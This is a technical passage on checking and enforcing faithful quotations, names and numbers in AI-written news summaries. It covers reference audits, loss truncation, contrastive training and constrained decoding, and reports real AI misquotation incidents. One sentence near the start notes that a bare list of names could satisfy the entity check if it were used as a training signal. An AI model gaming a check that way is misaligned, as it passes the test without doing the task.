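The summary must contain at least four different entities, all of which must be in the source document. Four is a sensible minimum for the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles they used, because Nan and colleagues counted about five entities per reference summary. It would be too high for XSum, where the average is about two. The acceptable Elm Street summary from the beginning would fail because it names only Elm Street and Ruiz. A publisher should base the minimum on the summaries it wants. A bare list of names can also satisfy the constraint, which matters if the checker is later used as a training signal.

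### Numbers

The number checker first converts the numbers and dates in both texts to a standard form, so that "seven" equals "7" and "$2.1 billion" equals "$2,100,000,000". Nan and colleagues left dates, times and numerals out of their matching when they filtered training data, because the same value can be written in so many ways.

The checker then accepts any number that appears in the source or that it can compute from numbers in the source. It needs to allow computed numbers because good summaries often include them. For example, a summary of the 7–2 vote can correctly state that nine members voted or that the motion passed by five votes.

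Each extra operation lets more invented numbers through. If the program may multiply, the 7–2 vote also yields 14, and a summary can pass with an invented claim that 14 shops closed. A source document with 20 numbers has 190 pairs, so addition and subtraction can produce up to 380 further values. Rounding the results adds more. One remedy is to combine only numbers with the same unit, such as votes with votes. Another is to have the model supply its calculation (here, 7 − 2 = 5) in a separate field, so that the program can check the arithmetic and an editor can check that the calculation makes sense.

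A number checker can wrongly reject a summary that counts things in the document, even if the checker can do arithmetic. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a summary by BertS2S that reported the arrest of three fugitives. The article did involve three fugitives, but the number "three" did not appear in it in any form, so the number checker rejects the summary. To count them, a program would first have to work out which people in the article are fugitives. The paper's own correction system changed "three" to "two", which made a correct sentence false.

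### What the checks catch

The table shows the results of running the three checkers on the faulty Elm Street sentences. The name check has no minimum here because each text is a single sentence.

| Sentence | Error type | Quotation check | Name check | Number check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the council voted to keep the bridge open | intrinsic | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| B: the bridge was built in 1931 | extrinsic | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
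| C: "survive" in place of "wait" | intrinsic | **rejects** | accepts | accepts |
| D: Ruiz's remark given to Okafor | intrinsic | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| E: invented remark about steel | extrinsic | **rejects** | accepts | accepts |

The quotation check rejects one intrinsic error (C) and one extrinsic error (E), but misses other errors of both types. Whether it catches an error depends on whether the error is inside quotation marks. Sentences A and D pass all three checks because every name and quotation in them comes from the item.

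Sentence D has a close parallel in a real dataset. *Mitigating Intrinsic Named Entity-Related Hallucinations of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Shen, Liang and Xuan, 2023) quotes an article in which the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights put the death toll of the civil war at 310,000 and the UN put it at 220,000 or more. The model's summary began "U.N.: More than 310,000 people have been killed in Syria". Both the UN and the number occur in the article, but the number came from the Observatory.

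A publisher can catch some errors like D by requiring that the name a summary attaches to a quotation also occur in the source sentence containing the quotation. Okafor's name isn't in the sentence with Ruiz's remark, so D fails. The rule would also reject correct summaries when the source names the speaker in one sentence and continues with "she said" in the next. The error in sentence A is harder to catch because a program has to compare meanings to find it. A classifier can attempt this by producing an entailment score, an estimate of whether a statement follows from the source, but the score can be wrong.

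Figures from Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how many hallucinations the name and number checks could catch. Across the four systems in the 2020 annotation study, the share of hallucinations that involved names or quantities ranged from 57% for BertS2S to 80% for TranS2S. The checks would catch fewer, because some of these errors misuse a name that occurs in the article.

Making a summary pass can also introduce new errors. The correction system by Chen and colleagues replaced suspect names and numbers with others of the same kind from the article. Human annotators judged 95 of the changed summaries:

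| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

More of the summaries were faithful afterwards, but many of the remaining errors were now of a kind that a name or number check could not find. One summary gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which was true but not in the article. The system changed it to 39, a number from the article.

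### Misquotations in use

The EBU study found significant problems in 12% of answers with direct quotations, but the share that would fail the quotation checker could be higher or lower. The 12% includes answers that name the wrong speaker, as sentence D does, and the checker accepts those. It leaves out lesser problems, which the journalists recorded separately, and some of those may be small changes of wording that the checker would reject.

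How often readers see a misquotation also depends on how often the assistant quotes. Copilot used direct quotations in 190 of its 675 answers, and about eight of those 190 had significant problems. Gemini used them in 290 of 675, and about 58 of those had significant problems. That is roughly 1% of all Copilot's answers and 9% of Gemini's. The EBU tested free versions, with ChatGPT running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

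Journalists using AI tools have also published misquotations. In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) states that the article contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool". Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports that Shambaugh had pointed out that the words were not his. *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* reports the reporter's explanation that he had been ill and had tried to use an experimental tool to "extract relevant verbatim source material". The quotation checker compares the output of such a tool with the source text.

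The *New York Times* made a similar mistake that spring when it quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats". Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* dates the article to 14 April and the correction to 1 May. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper explained that the remark was a summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". A checker with a transcript of the speech could have tested the wording before publication, if it did not exempt one-word quotations.

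Human editing doesn't reliably catch these errors. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that his book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He later found 26 faulty quotations in it.

Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a list of such incidents for the trade publication Press Gazette, along with cases of fake authors and undeclared AI use. These cases show that misquotations get published, but they can't give a violation rate because nobody has counted the articles in which journalists used the same tools without error.

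The quotation checker also depends on the source document being genuine. Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* corrects a broadcast in which the presenter read out a remark attributed to the author Naomi Klein in a widely shared graphic. The remark was AI-generated, but Klein said she thought it was hers when she first saw it. When she searched for its origin, Gemini gave her other AI-generated material as the source. If a summariser received the graphic as its source document and copied the remark exactly, the quotation checker would return 1.

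## Training on example summaries: why likelihood does not enforce the constraint

A publisher with a working quotation checker still needs a summariser whose output passes the check. Likelihood training on reference summaries, the obvious approach, does not enforce this, because the loss depends only on how probable the model makes the references and does not use the checker. The model can learn the rule only from how the references use quotations, so it matters whether the references follow the rule.

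### References that break the rule

Let p(x|c) be the probability that a human writer, given source document c, produces the summary x, and let π be the model in training. Averaged over many references, the loss is

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖π)

H(p) is the entropy of the human summaries, a measure of how much they vary for the same document. Training cannot change it, so the loss is lowest when KL(p‖π) is zero, which happens only when π equals p. If 12% of the human summaries contain an altered quotation, the model with the lowest possible loss misquotes in 12% of its samples, and a model that misquoted less often would have a higher loss.

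Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, explain why even a few bad references matter. A model that assigns zero probability to even one reference has an infinite loss, so it must give some probability to every kind of text in the training data, including invented details. In one of their examples, a news item reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the reference headline ends with "Thursday" although the item mentions no day. A model that learns to make "Thursday" probable here will also add days to other headlines.

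Models can learn whole phrases in the same way. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, examined Cochrane, a dataset of medical abstracts with summaries by experts. Some of these summaries say the evidence is current to a date that is not in the abstract. BART, a pretrained language model of about 400 million parameters, ended one of its summaries with "The evidence is up-to-date as of February 2019." Another system gave two dates, May 2017 and March 2017, in a single summary. Both systems had learned to include a date, but the source didn't contain one to copy.

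### Auditing the references

A publisher can measure how often the references violate the constraint by running the checker on each one with its source document. A model that fits the references perfectly should produce samples that fail at the same rate. Calculating this rate separately for references that contain quotations is useful, because references without quotations always pass.

Flores and Cohan ran an audit of this kind, checking names, dates, numbers and, in medical texts, specific conditions. They took the first 100 references from each of five test sets and counted those with at least one item missing from the source. The count was 14 for ASSET (simplified sentences), 68 for Cochrane, 74 for CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 80 for MedEasi (simplified medical sentences) and 83 for XSum, the BBC collection in which human annotators had also found errors in most references. They also tried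 GPT-4 as a judge, but it did not flag the unsupported dates in the Cochrane references, which a string comparison finds easily.

The result of an audit depends heavily on the details of the check. Flores and Cohan later removed faulty examples from the CNN and *Daily Mail* training set and lost only 35% of the pairs, about half the share the audit would suggest. For Cochrane they lost 93%, well above the audit's 68%. In that audit, they had manually excluded common words such as "disease" that the program had mistaken for specific conditions. A publisher should therefore read a sample of the rejected references to see how many are false alarms before deleting anything.

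### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto's method, loss truncation, removes suspect references without a checker. It assumes that a reference with an invented detail is harder to predict and so has a higher loss. Kang and Hashimoto tested this by sorting 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a dataset of news articles and their headlines. Of these, 35% required facts missing from the text, and their average loss was 34.3, against 20.5 for the headlines that followed from the text. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% required new facts.

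The procedure has three steps.

1. Train the model on all the data in the usual way. At the very start, losses reveal little about the quality of an example, and even a faulty reference helps the model learn fluent language.
2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the cutoff that separates the fraction c with the highest losses from the rest.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of any example above the cutoff to zero, so that it no longer changes the model. Recalculate the cutoff regularly.

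On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set c to 0.6, which means that training ignored about 60% of the examples from step 3 onwards.

Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline was in the article. The new system averaged 3.79, ahead of the human headlines at 3.63 and an ordinarily trained model with beam search at 3.51. For each article, the new system used the truncated model to generate a batch of candidate headlines and picked one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss. The workers did not rate the truncated model without this selection, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training.

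Loss truncation also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but a weak one. It concerns the total variation distance between the model and the human summaries, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of texts. Texts that break the quotation rule are one such set, so a small distance would mean that the model's violation rate is close to that of the references. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

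(total variation distance)² ≤ ½ KL(pₜ‖π) + 2c + c²

where pₜ is the distribution of the references that remain after truncation. With c = 0.6, the last two terms add up to 1.56. Since the distance can never exceed 1, the bound says nothing at this setting. A smaller c shrinks these two terms, but it also keeps more of the hard-to-predict references in pₜ, which can raise the KL term. Even a tight bound would only tie the model to the original references, including the faulty ones.

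### Why invented names survive truncation

Flores and Cohan tested loss truncation on their five datasets. They took a BART model already trained on XSum and trained it further on each dataset, ignoring the 20% of examples with the highest loss. They also tried three variants. In one, they chose which examples to ignore using only the loss on names, dates and other entities. In the other two, they used the entity check to clean the data before training, deleting either the sentences that failed or the whole example. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least one unsupported entity.

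| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation by entity loss | Faulty sentences deleted | Faulty examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/*Daily Mail* | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

Loss truncation lowered the rate on every dataset, but on the two news datasets more than half of the outputs still failed. This was because the losses of faulty and sound references overlapped so much that any cutoff would either keep many faulty references or discard many sound ones. Before the further training, the two groups had practically the same average loss. After one pass through the data, the faulty references had a higher average, but often only slightly (0.049 against 0.043 on XSum, and 0.134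 against 0.112 on CNN and the *Daily Mail*).

One reason for the overlap is that an error usually affects only a few words. Suppose a 24-token summary has an average loss of 1.0 per token, and an invented name raises the loss of one token to 5. The summary's average rises only to 1.17, a difference that ordinary variation between summaries can easily hide. In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) suggest this explanation for their results on XSum, where perhaps three or four words in a 20-word summary are wrong. Truncating the loss for individual tokens improved factual accuracy, as scored by a classifier, but truncating it for whole summaries did not.

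Their method works well on a reference stating that the rugby player Jack Lam had signed a new two-year contract "until 2018". The article gives neither his first name nor the year, and late in training the method ignored the tokens "Jack", "until" and "2018". But it kept "year", because "year" is easy to predict after "two". The method can therefore ignore the first token of an invented phrase and keep the rest.

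Looking only at entities has a similar purpose. On Cochrane, it halved the rate achieved by ordinary truncation. It hardly helped on XSum, because invented entities there had a lower average loss than genuine ones (0.95 against 1.35).

A high loss can also have an innocent cause. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, point out that a model may give the reference word a low probability because several other words would be equally good. If the reference has "house", the model may have spread its probability over "building", "hotel" and "mansion". They therefore measure the distance between the model's probabilities and a distribution that gives the reference token a probability of 1:

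error norm = √[ (1 − π(r))² + Σ π(w)² ]

where r is the reference token and the sum runs over all other tokens w. Suppose that r has a probability of 0.05. If 19 other words also have 0.05 each, the error norm is 0.97. If a single other word has 0.95, the norm is 1.34. The loss is 3.0 in both cases, but only the second suggests an error in the data, and training ignores tokens with a high norm. On CNN and the *Daily Mail*, this changed the ROUGE scores by less than one point compared with ordinary training. As a measure of word overlap, ROUGE cannot show whether the summaries became more faithful.

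All these methods assume that when the model and the reference disagree strongly, the reference is wrong, which is risky for quotations. Suppose the model gives "survive" a probability of 0.95 after "We cannot", but the reference correctly has "wait". The loss and the error norm are both high, so either method could discard the example that would correct the model. People also say surprising things, and a faithful quotation has to keep them. A publisher with a checker can test each reference directly instead of guessing from the loss.

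If the references that fail are deleted, the model will learn to quote less often. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 references contain quotations and that half of those 400 are faulty. Deleting the faulty ones lowers the share of references with quotations from 40% to 25% (200 of 800). It is better to restore the original wording from the source document where possible, and to delete only references with invented quotations.

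### References that all obey the rule

Suppose the publisher has repaired or removed every faulty reference. A model that fit the data perfectly would then produce no violations, but no real model fits perfectly, and the loss does little to make violations rare.

To see this, let v be the violation rate of the model for source document c, meaning the total probability that π gives to texts that break the rule. If we discard those texts and scale up the others so that their probabilities add up to 1, each text x that obeys the rule has the probability

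π(x | c, obeys) = π(x|c) / (1 − v)

Since every reference obeys the rule, the sum in the KL divergence includes only texts of this kind. Replacing π(x|c) with (1 − v) π(x | c, obeys) gives

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x|c) log [ p(x|c) / ((1 − v) π(x | c, obeys)) ]
= −log(1 − v) + KL(p ‖ π given compliance)

The last term measures how well the model's rule-abiding texts match the human summaries. The entire penalty for breaking the rule is −log(1 − v), which is 0.29 nats (the unit of loss for natural logarithms) at a violation rate of 25% and 0.01 nats at 1%.

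These are tiny amounts compared with the loss for a whole summary. At 2 nats per token, a 60-token summary has a loss of 120 nats. Cutting the violation rate from 25% to 1% would lower the loss by 0.28 nats, or about 0.2%. Raising the probability of one ordinary word from 0.40 to 0.53 would lower it just as much. Cutting the violation rate from 1% to zero would lower the loss by another 0.01 nats, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the total.

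Because neither term in the formula can be negative, a model with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats or less has a violation rate of at most 1%. But nobody can calculate the divergence from the training loss alone, because the loss also includes the entropy H(p), which is unknown. A model with a loss of 120 nats could have a violation rate of zero or 25%. A publisher has to measure the rate by generating summaries and running the checker on them.

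The loss also does not distinguish a misquotation from a harmless change of wording. In the sentence "The council voted to close the Elm Street bridge," if the model gives "close" a probability of 0.80 and "shut" 0.15, the loss for that token is 0.22. The loss is also 0.22 if the model gives "wait" 0.80 and "survive" 0.15 inside Ruiz's remark, even though replacing "close" with "shut" is an acceptable paraphrase and replacing "wait" with "survive" misquotes Ruiz.

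The push towards the right word also weakens as the model improves. A language model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. For each example, training pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − π(r), where π(r) is the probability the model gives that token. This is 0.20 when the probability is 0.80, but only 0.01 when it is 0.99. A publisher could multiply the loss on tokens inside quotation marks by ten, which would make exact copying more important relative to everything else, but the push would still shrink as the probability rose.

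### Long quotations

A quotation is exact only if every token in it is right. Even if the model samples each token independently with 99% accuracy, it reproduces a 30-token quotation exactly with a probability of 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

| Accuracy per token | Exact 6-token quotation | Exact 30-token quotation |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 74.0% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

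Ruiz's remark has six words, so it belongs in the middle column. The calculation is a simplification, because errors cluster in difficult places such as unusual words. It applies to sampling, whereas greedy decoding copies the quotation exactly as long as the right token is the most probable one at every step, whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99. If another token is more probable at even one step, the quotation will be wrong every time.

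Another gap is that the model learns only to continue correct text, but in use it continues its own output. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* describes how this difference, called exposure bias, lets an early mistake lead to a chain of errors, since training gives no corrective feedback on the wrong token.

When a quotation must be exact, the first wrong word breaks the rule, and further errors do not change the checker's result. Exposure bias matters more when the model opens a quotation badly. Suppose the model has written *Ruiz said "The*. No quotation in the Elm Street item contains "the", so every ending breaks the rule. The clean references never contain such a beginning, and the model has not been trained to recover from one. It continues with something plausible, such as "steel is rusted through", which produces sentence E.

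### Why the probability never reaches zero

Even a very well trained model gives every wrong token some probability, because of the formula that turns scores into probabilities. The formula is called the softmax:

π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every token has a positive probability and so does every text, including every misquotation. The strict definition of a hard constraint by Kim and colleagues, which requires a probability of exactly zero, is therefore out of reach for training alone.

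The remaining probability can be very small. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 other tokens, each with a score 20 points below that of the right one. Together they have a probability of about 0.0001, so about three in every thousand 30-token quotations would contain an error. With a gap of only 10 points, the right token would have a probability of 0.31, because the small probabilities of so many wrong tokens add up.

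### Whether a model can learn the rule anyway

A model can still learn the rule in principle. If it matched clean references perfectly, KL(p‖π) and v would both be zero. A softmax model can only approach this limit, but it can get arbitrarily close. In practice, the obstacles are the finite number of references, the model's limited capacity, and the tiny gain in likelihood from removing the last violations.

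Exact copying is also one of the easier things for a model to learn. Goyal and colleagues saved copies of BART and another model, PEGASUS, at ten stages of training on three news datasets. On all three, the models copied heavily from the source early in training and rephrased more later. On XSum, the models picked up the invented details in the references later in training, and further training gradually increased their factual errors. A publisher with clean references therefore has an advantage over one training on XSum's BBC data.

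Kalai and colleagues are more pessimistic about language models in general. They argue that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. They are mainly concerned with facts that a model must have learned in training, such as a date that appears once in the data. Reproducing a quotation in a summary is easier, because the words are in the source document. Still, their argument gives reason to doubt that error-free reference summaries would be enough to prevent errors.

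The last column of the table above comes closest to a direct test. Flores and Cohan deleted every training example that failed their entity check and trained on the rest. On CNN and the *Daily Mail*, 66.7% of the outputs still contained an unsupported entity, only slightly fewer than the 68.1% after ordinary training. The rate rose on ASSET. The test is imperfect because the starting model had already learned from XSum's faulty references and was trained further for only one pass through the data. The large difference between the audit and the number of deleted examples suggests that the check may also have missed many faulty references. Each figure comes from a single run.

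A model can also lower its loss without paying attention to the source. Song, Park and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency* by pairing summaries with the wrong articles. They paired an article about bee-eaters nesting in a quarry with a summary that ended with a man in a new job being told to "just go make us a lot of money". When BART trained on XSum had to predict the last word of the quotation, its five most probable choices were "honey", "bread", "tea", "coffee" and "money". None of these came from a remark in the article. The model relied on the preceding words and perhaps, in the case of "honey", on the article's mention of bee-eaters.

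Choosing which reference summaries to train on can reduce this tendency a little. Song and colleagues estimated how hard each XSum summary was to predict with and without its article, then trained BART on the half where the article helped most. The model scored 21.40 on QuestEval, an automatic measure that generates questions about the article and the summary and compares the answers. It scored 20.77 after training on the other half. On CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the same split made almost no difference.

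### Training on faulty summaries

Likelihood training gives a model only examples of what to write. Song and colleagues note that it does not explicitly guide the model to distinguish consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. Several methods therefore add faulty summaries to the training data as negative examples. For the quotation rule, a program can generate as many of these as a publisher needs by changing a word inside a genuine quotation (as in sentence C), inserting an invented quotation (E), or swapping speakers (D). The quotation checker would not detect swapped speakers.

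Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a negative example. For a faulty summary with tokens n₁, n₂, …, the extra loss is

loss = −Σ log(1 − π(nₜ | n₁ … nₜ₋₁, c))

which is large when the model gives the faulty text a high probability. The drawback is that most words in a faulty summary are correct. If sentence C is the negative example, "survive" with a probability of 0.15 adds 0.16 to the loss. The word "cannot", which is correct and may have a probability of 0.95, adds 3.0. Training therefore pushes hardest against some of the words that the model should keep.

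Song and colleagues observed this in experiments with BART, trained on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The average probability that the model gave to the important words of correct, largely copied summaries was 0.775 with ordinary training and 0.339 with unlikelihood training. When the same summaries were paired with the wrong article, the average fell from 0.085 to 0.016. The model therefore became more sensitive to the source, but it also gave less probability to correct text. A publisher whose checker reports where a quotation first departs from the source could apply the unlikelihood penalty only to that token.

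Contrastive training compares whole summaries instead. In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) used it to train BART and PEGASUS on the XSum and CNN/Daily Mail datasets. They needed at least two good summaries for each article, so they paraphrased the reference by translating it into German and back. They discarded paraphrases that introduced new names or changed the words inside quotations.

To produce faulty summaries, they swapped a name in the reference for another of the same kind from the article, which creates an intrinsic error. They also blanked out names and had BART fill the gaps without seeing the article, which mostly creates extrinsic errors. In one reference, a rare owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" became an owl found in a field in South Yorkshire. Finally, they used summaries that the trained model itself had generated with a low probability on a name or number, which they had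 found often indicates an extrinsic error.

The model represents each summary as a list of numbers, h. For two good summaries i and j, the contrastive loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ)) / Σ exp(sim(hᵢ, hₖ)) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1, and the sum runs over all the other good and faulty summaries of the article. Suppose that there is one faulty summary. If the two good summaries have a similarity of 0.9 and the faulty one has 0.8, the loss is 0.64. If the similarity of the faulty one falls to 0, the loss falls to 0.34. Training thus moves good summaries closer together and faulty ones further away. Cao and Wang added this loss to the ordinary one, so the model still learned to write the reference summaries.

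For 100 articles from each dataset, human judges compared the resulting summaries with those from ordinary training. On XSum, the version trained on the model's own low-confidence summaries was more factually consistent in 31.3% of comparisons and less consistent in 7.0%, and the rest were ties. For unlikelihood training, the figures were 26.3% and 11.7%. On CNN and the *Daily Mail*, contrastive training was more consistent in 20.0% of comparisons and less consistent in 2.3%. On XSum, however, the judges found its summaries less informative in 13.0% of comparisons and more informative in 8.7%.

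According to the judges' labels, contrastive training reduced both intrinsic and extrinsic errors on both datasets. Its advantage over unlikelihood training was clearest for extrinsic errors. It also corrected wrong names and numbers more often, while the other methods were more likely to delete them. For quotations, that would mean restoring "wait" instead of dropping Ruiz's remark. However, most comparisons ended in a tie. Contrastive training also uses the same softmax, so faulty summaries remain possible.

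The choice of negative examples also matters. Cao and Wang used summaries with swapped names as negative examples when training BART on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Unlikelihood training lowered the model's score on FactCC, a classifier for factual consistency, from 49.07 to 32.37. Contrastive training on the same examples raised the original score slightly, to 50.96.

### Larger models and better data

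The experiments above used models that are small by today's standards, and stronger models do better. In 2021, 58.7% of BART's XSum summaries contained an extrinsic error, compared with 44.0% for PEGASUS, which had learned from more text. When Flores and Cohan repeated loss truncation with Flan-T5, the share of outputs with unsupported entities fell from 58.8% to 25.7% on CNN and the *Daily Mail*. On XSum it fell only from 72.6% to 60.9%, which suggests that a better model can't make up for references as faulty as XSum's.

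The best evidence on current models comes from tests of word-for-word quotation. *VetScore* (2026) examined answers to veterinary questions in which each model had to supply excerpts from its sources. The share of excerpts that matched the source exactly was 93% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Allowing for ellipses raised the share to 95% for Gemini and 93% for GPT-5.4. In the medical test by Zhang and colleagues, the strongest models reached 100%, while two smaller ones scored below 70%.

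Most of the mismatches in *VetScore* were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. Of 100 unmatched excerpts used to test the classifier that sorted the mismatches, 44 were paraphrases, 37 had formatting differences and 19 were at least partly fabricated. A faithful paraphrase inside quotation marks breaks the rule just as a fabrication does, although a vet may not mind it.

Newer models are not always better at choosing quotations that support their claims. Among claims paired with a genuine quotation, Zhang and colleagues found that the quotation fully supported 36.2% of those by gpt-4.1-mini, 79.0% of those by gpt-5-mini, and 62.4% of those by the later gpt-5.4-mini. Longer claims tended to have less support. With gpt-5.4-mini, the share that was fully supported fell from 77.2% for claims under 25 words to 51.5% for those of 35 words or more.

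These comparisons do not isolate the effect of size or of cleaner data, because the models also differ in their training methods. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the original and cleaned versions of the same references, then run the same checker on each model's output.

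## Enforcing the constraint while the text is generated

Even after training, a model gives every misquotation some probability, because the softmax never returns zero. Constrained decoding removes that probability without further training. At each step, a program finds the tokens that would break the rule and sets their scores to minus infinity, which is usually called masking. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the model cannot produce those tokens.

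### A decoder with two states

To enforce the quotation rule, the decoder has to track whether the text is inside quotation marks. It has two states, free text and quotation, and follows these steps.

1. Before generation starts, extract the quotations from the source document and index every run of words in them.
2. In the free-text state, allow every token. An opening quotation mark switches the decoder to the quotation state. If the source document has no quotations, forbid opening marks altogether.
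3. In the quotation state, take the words since the opening mark and allow only next words that make a longer run in the index.
4. Allow the closing mark only where a quotation may end, and then return to free text.
5. Forbid the end of the text in the quotation state, so that every opening mark has a partner.

The new probability of a token w is

q(w) = π(w) / α if the decoder allows w, and 0 otherwise

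where π(w) is the model's own probability for w after the text so far, and α is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. Dividing by α makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

The Elm Street item contains two quotations, one by Ruiz and one by Okafor. In the version shown here, a quotation may start at any word but must end where the speaker's remark ends.

| Text so far | What the decoder allows next |
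|---|---|
| Ruiz said | anything |
| Ruiz said " | any of the 11 different words in the two remarks |
| Ruiz said "We | "cannot" or "will" |
| Ruiz said "We cannot | "wait" |
| Ruiz said "We cannot wait | "for" |
| Ruiz said "We cannot wait for another winter | the closing mark |

Suppose that after the opening mark the model gives "The" a probability of 0.50, "We" 0.30 and the other ten allowed words 0.02 in total. The decoder forbids "The", which would have led to sentence E, the invented remark about steel, because neither speaker uses the word. The allowed words have a total probability of 0.32, so the probability of "We" rises to 0.30/0.32, or about 0.94. Two words later, the mask rules out sentence C by removing "survive", and the probability of "wait" rises from 0.80 to 1.

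The words inside the quotation marks form a run in the index at every step, so they are guaranteed to form one when the quotation closes. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) sketches the general proof for rules written as regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns. It adds that the constraint does not change the scores of the allowed tokens, so the model can still produce any text that obeys the rule.

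The proof assumes that the program recognises every quotation mark, including curly and single ones, and that the text is complete. If the system reaches a length limit in the middle of a quotation, the quotation is never closed and the checker returns 0. The publisher has to either reserve enough tokens to finish the longest quotation or discard the text.

### Finding the allowed words

For a short news item, the program can search the quotations from the beginning at every step. For long documents, a suffix automaton is faster. It is a network of states connected by words, whose paths from the start are exactly the runs of consecutive words in the source. The automaton for the two Elm Street remarks has 12 states, the start and one for each different word. The state for "we" leads to "cannot" and "will", and the state for "winter" leads nowhere. At each step the decoder follows one connection,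 and the connections out of the new state give the allowed next words.

Systems that quote from large collections use a compressed index called an FM-index. *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022) uses one to guarantee that every generated string occurs somewhere in the collection. It rejects two simpler structures, the inverted index and the prefix tree. An inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, cannot search efficiently for phrases of arbitrary length, and a prefix tree would have to store every ending of every document separately. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) applies the same kind of mask and reports that the time to find the allowed tokens does not depend on the collection's size.

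### Where a quotation starts and ends

Tokens do not always match whole words. A model may split "winter" into "win" and "ter", so the decoder has to block the closing quotation mark after "win". Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. In the news item "wait" follows a space, but at the start of a quotation it follows the opening quotation mark, so a decoder that relies on an index of the source's tokens could block a correct quotation. Other tokens combine a comma with a quotation mark, so a single token can complete the remark and close the quotation.

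The decoder avoids these problems by comparing characters. It allows any token whose characters continue the quotation, regardless of how the tokeniser divided the source. Allowing only one way of splitting a word would still satisfy the rule, but it could force the model to continue from an unusual sequence of tokens and change text that was already correct.

A mask can also fail when the output and the source use different formats. In JSON, a common format for structured data, a quotation mark inside a string needs a backslash before it. A mask that allows only exact copies of the source would forbid that backslash, so the program should convert the output back to ordinary text before comparing it with the source.

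The checker accepts any run of whole words, so the decoder could let a quotation start and end almost anywhere. It could then write that Ruiz told the council to "wait for another winter". The four words are exact, but they reverse her meaning. Requiring quotations to start and end at sentence boundaries prevents this, but it also rules out useful short quotations. A compromise is to allow them to start or end at commas too. For the Elm Street remarks, either rule would leave only the two complete quotations.

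### What remains possible outside the marks

The mask has no effect in the free-text state, so the model can still reverse the vote (sentence A), name the wrong speaker (D) or misreport Ruiz's remark without quotation marks.

A publisher can prevent some misattributions by making the index depend on the speaker. After "Ruiz said", the decoder would allow only words from Ruiz's remark, so "will" could not follow "We". *1-PAGER* (2023) narrows its index similarly when it generates search keywords. Once it generates "Ten Commandments", it takes later keywords only from documents that contain that phrase. For quotations, a program would first have to match every remark to its speaker, and any mistake there would carry over to the summary. If the name comes after the quotation, the decoder has to restrict the name instead.

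Errors of meaning in free text cannot be checked by looking them up in an index. Sridhar and Visser (2022), in *Improved Beam Search for Hallucination Mitigation in Abstractive Summarization*, steer beam search with an entailment score. They complete each partial summary, score the result against the article, and combine that score with the model's probability. In one example, ordinary decoding produced a summary saying that the tennis player Venus Williams had died in a car crash, when a 78-year-old man had died. With the entailment score, the summaries no longer included this claim. On 50 articles, human raters gave the method 3.48 out of 5 for faithfulness, against 3.37 for ordinary beam search. The score only changes the ranking of the candidates, so the method can still select a false summary.

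### Why copy mechanisms give no guarantee

Before masks became common, researchers built copying into the model itself. The pointer-generator network by See and colleagues combines two sources of probability at each step:

P(w) = g · V(w) + (1 − g) · A(w)

V(w) is the probability of the word w in the model's general vocabulary, and A(w) is the share of the model's attention on places in the source document where w occurs. The model calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, at each step, and a small g favours copying.

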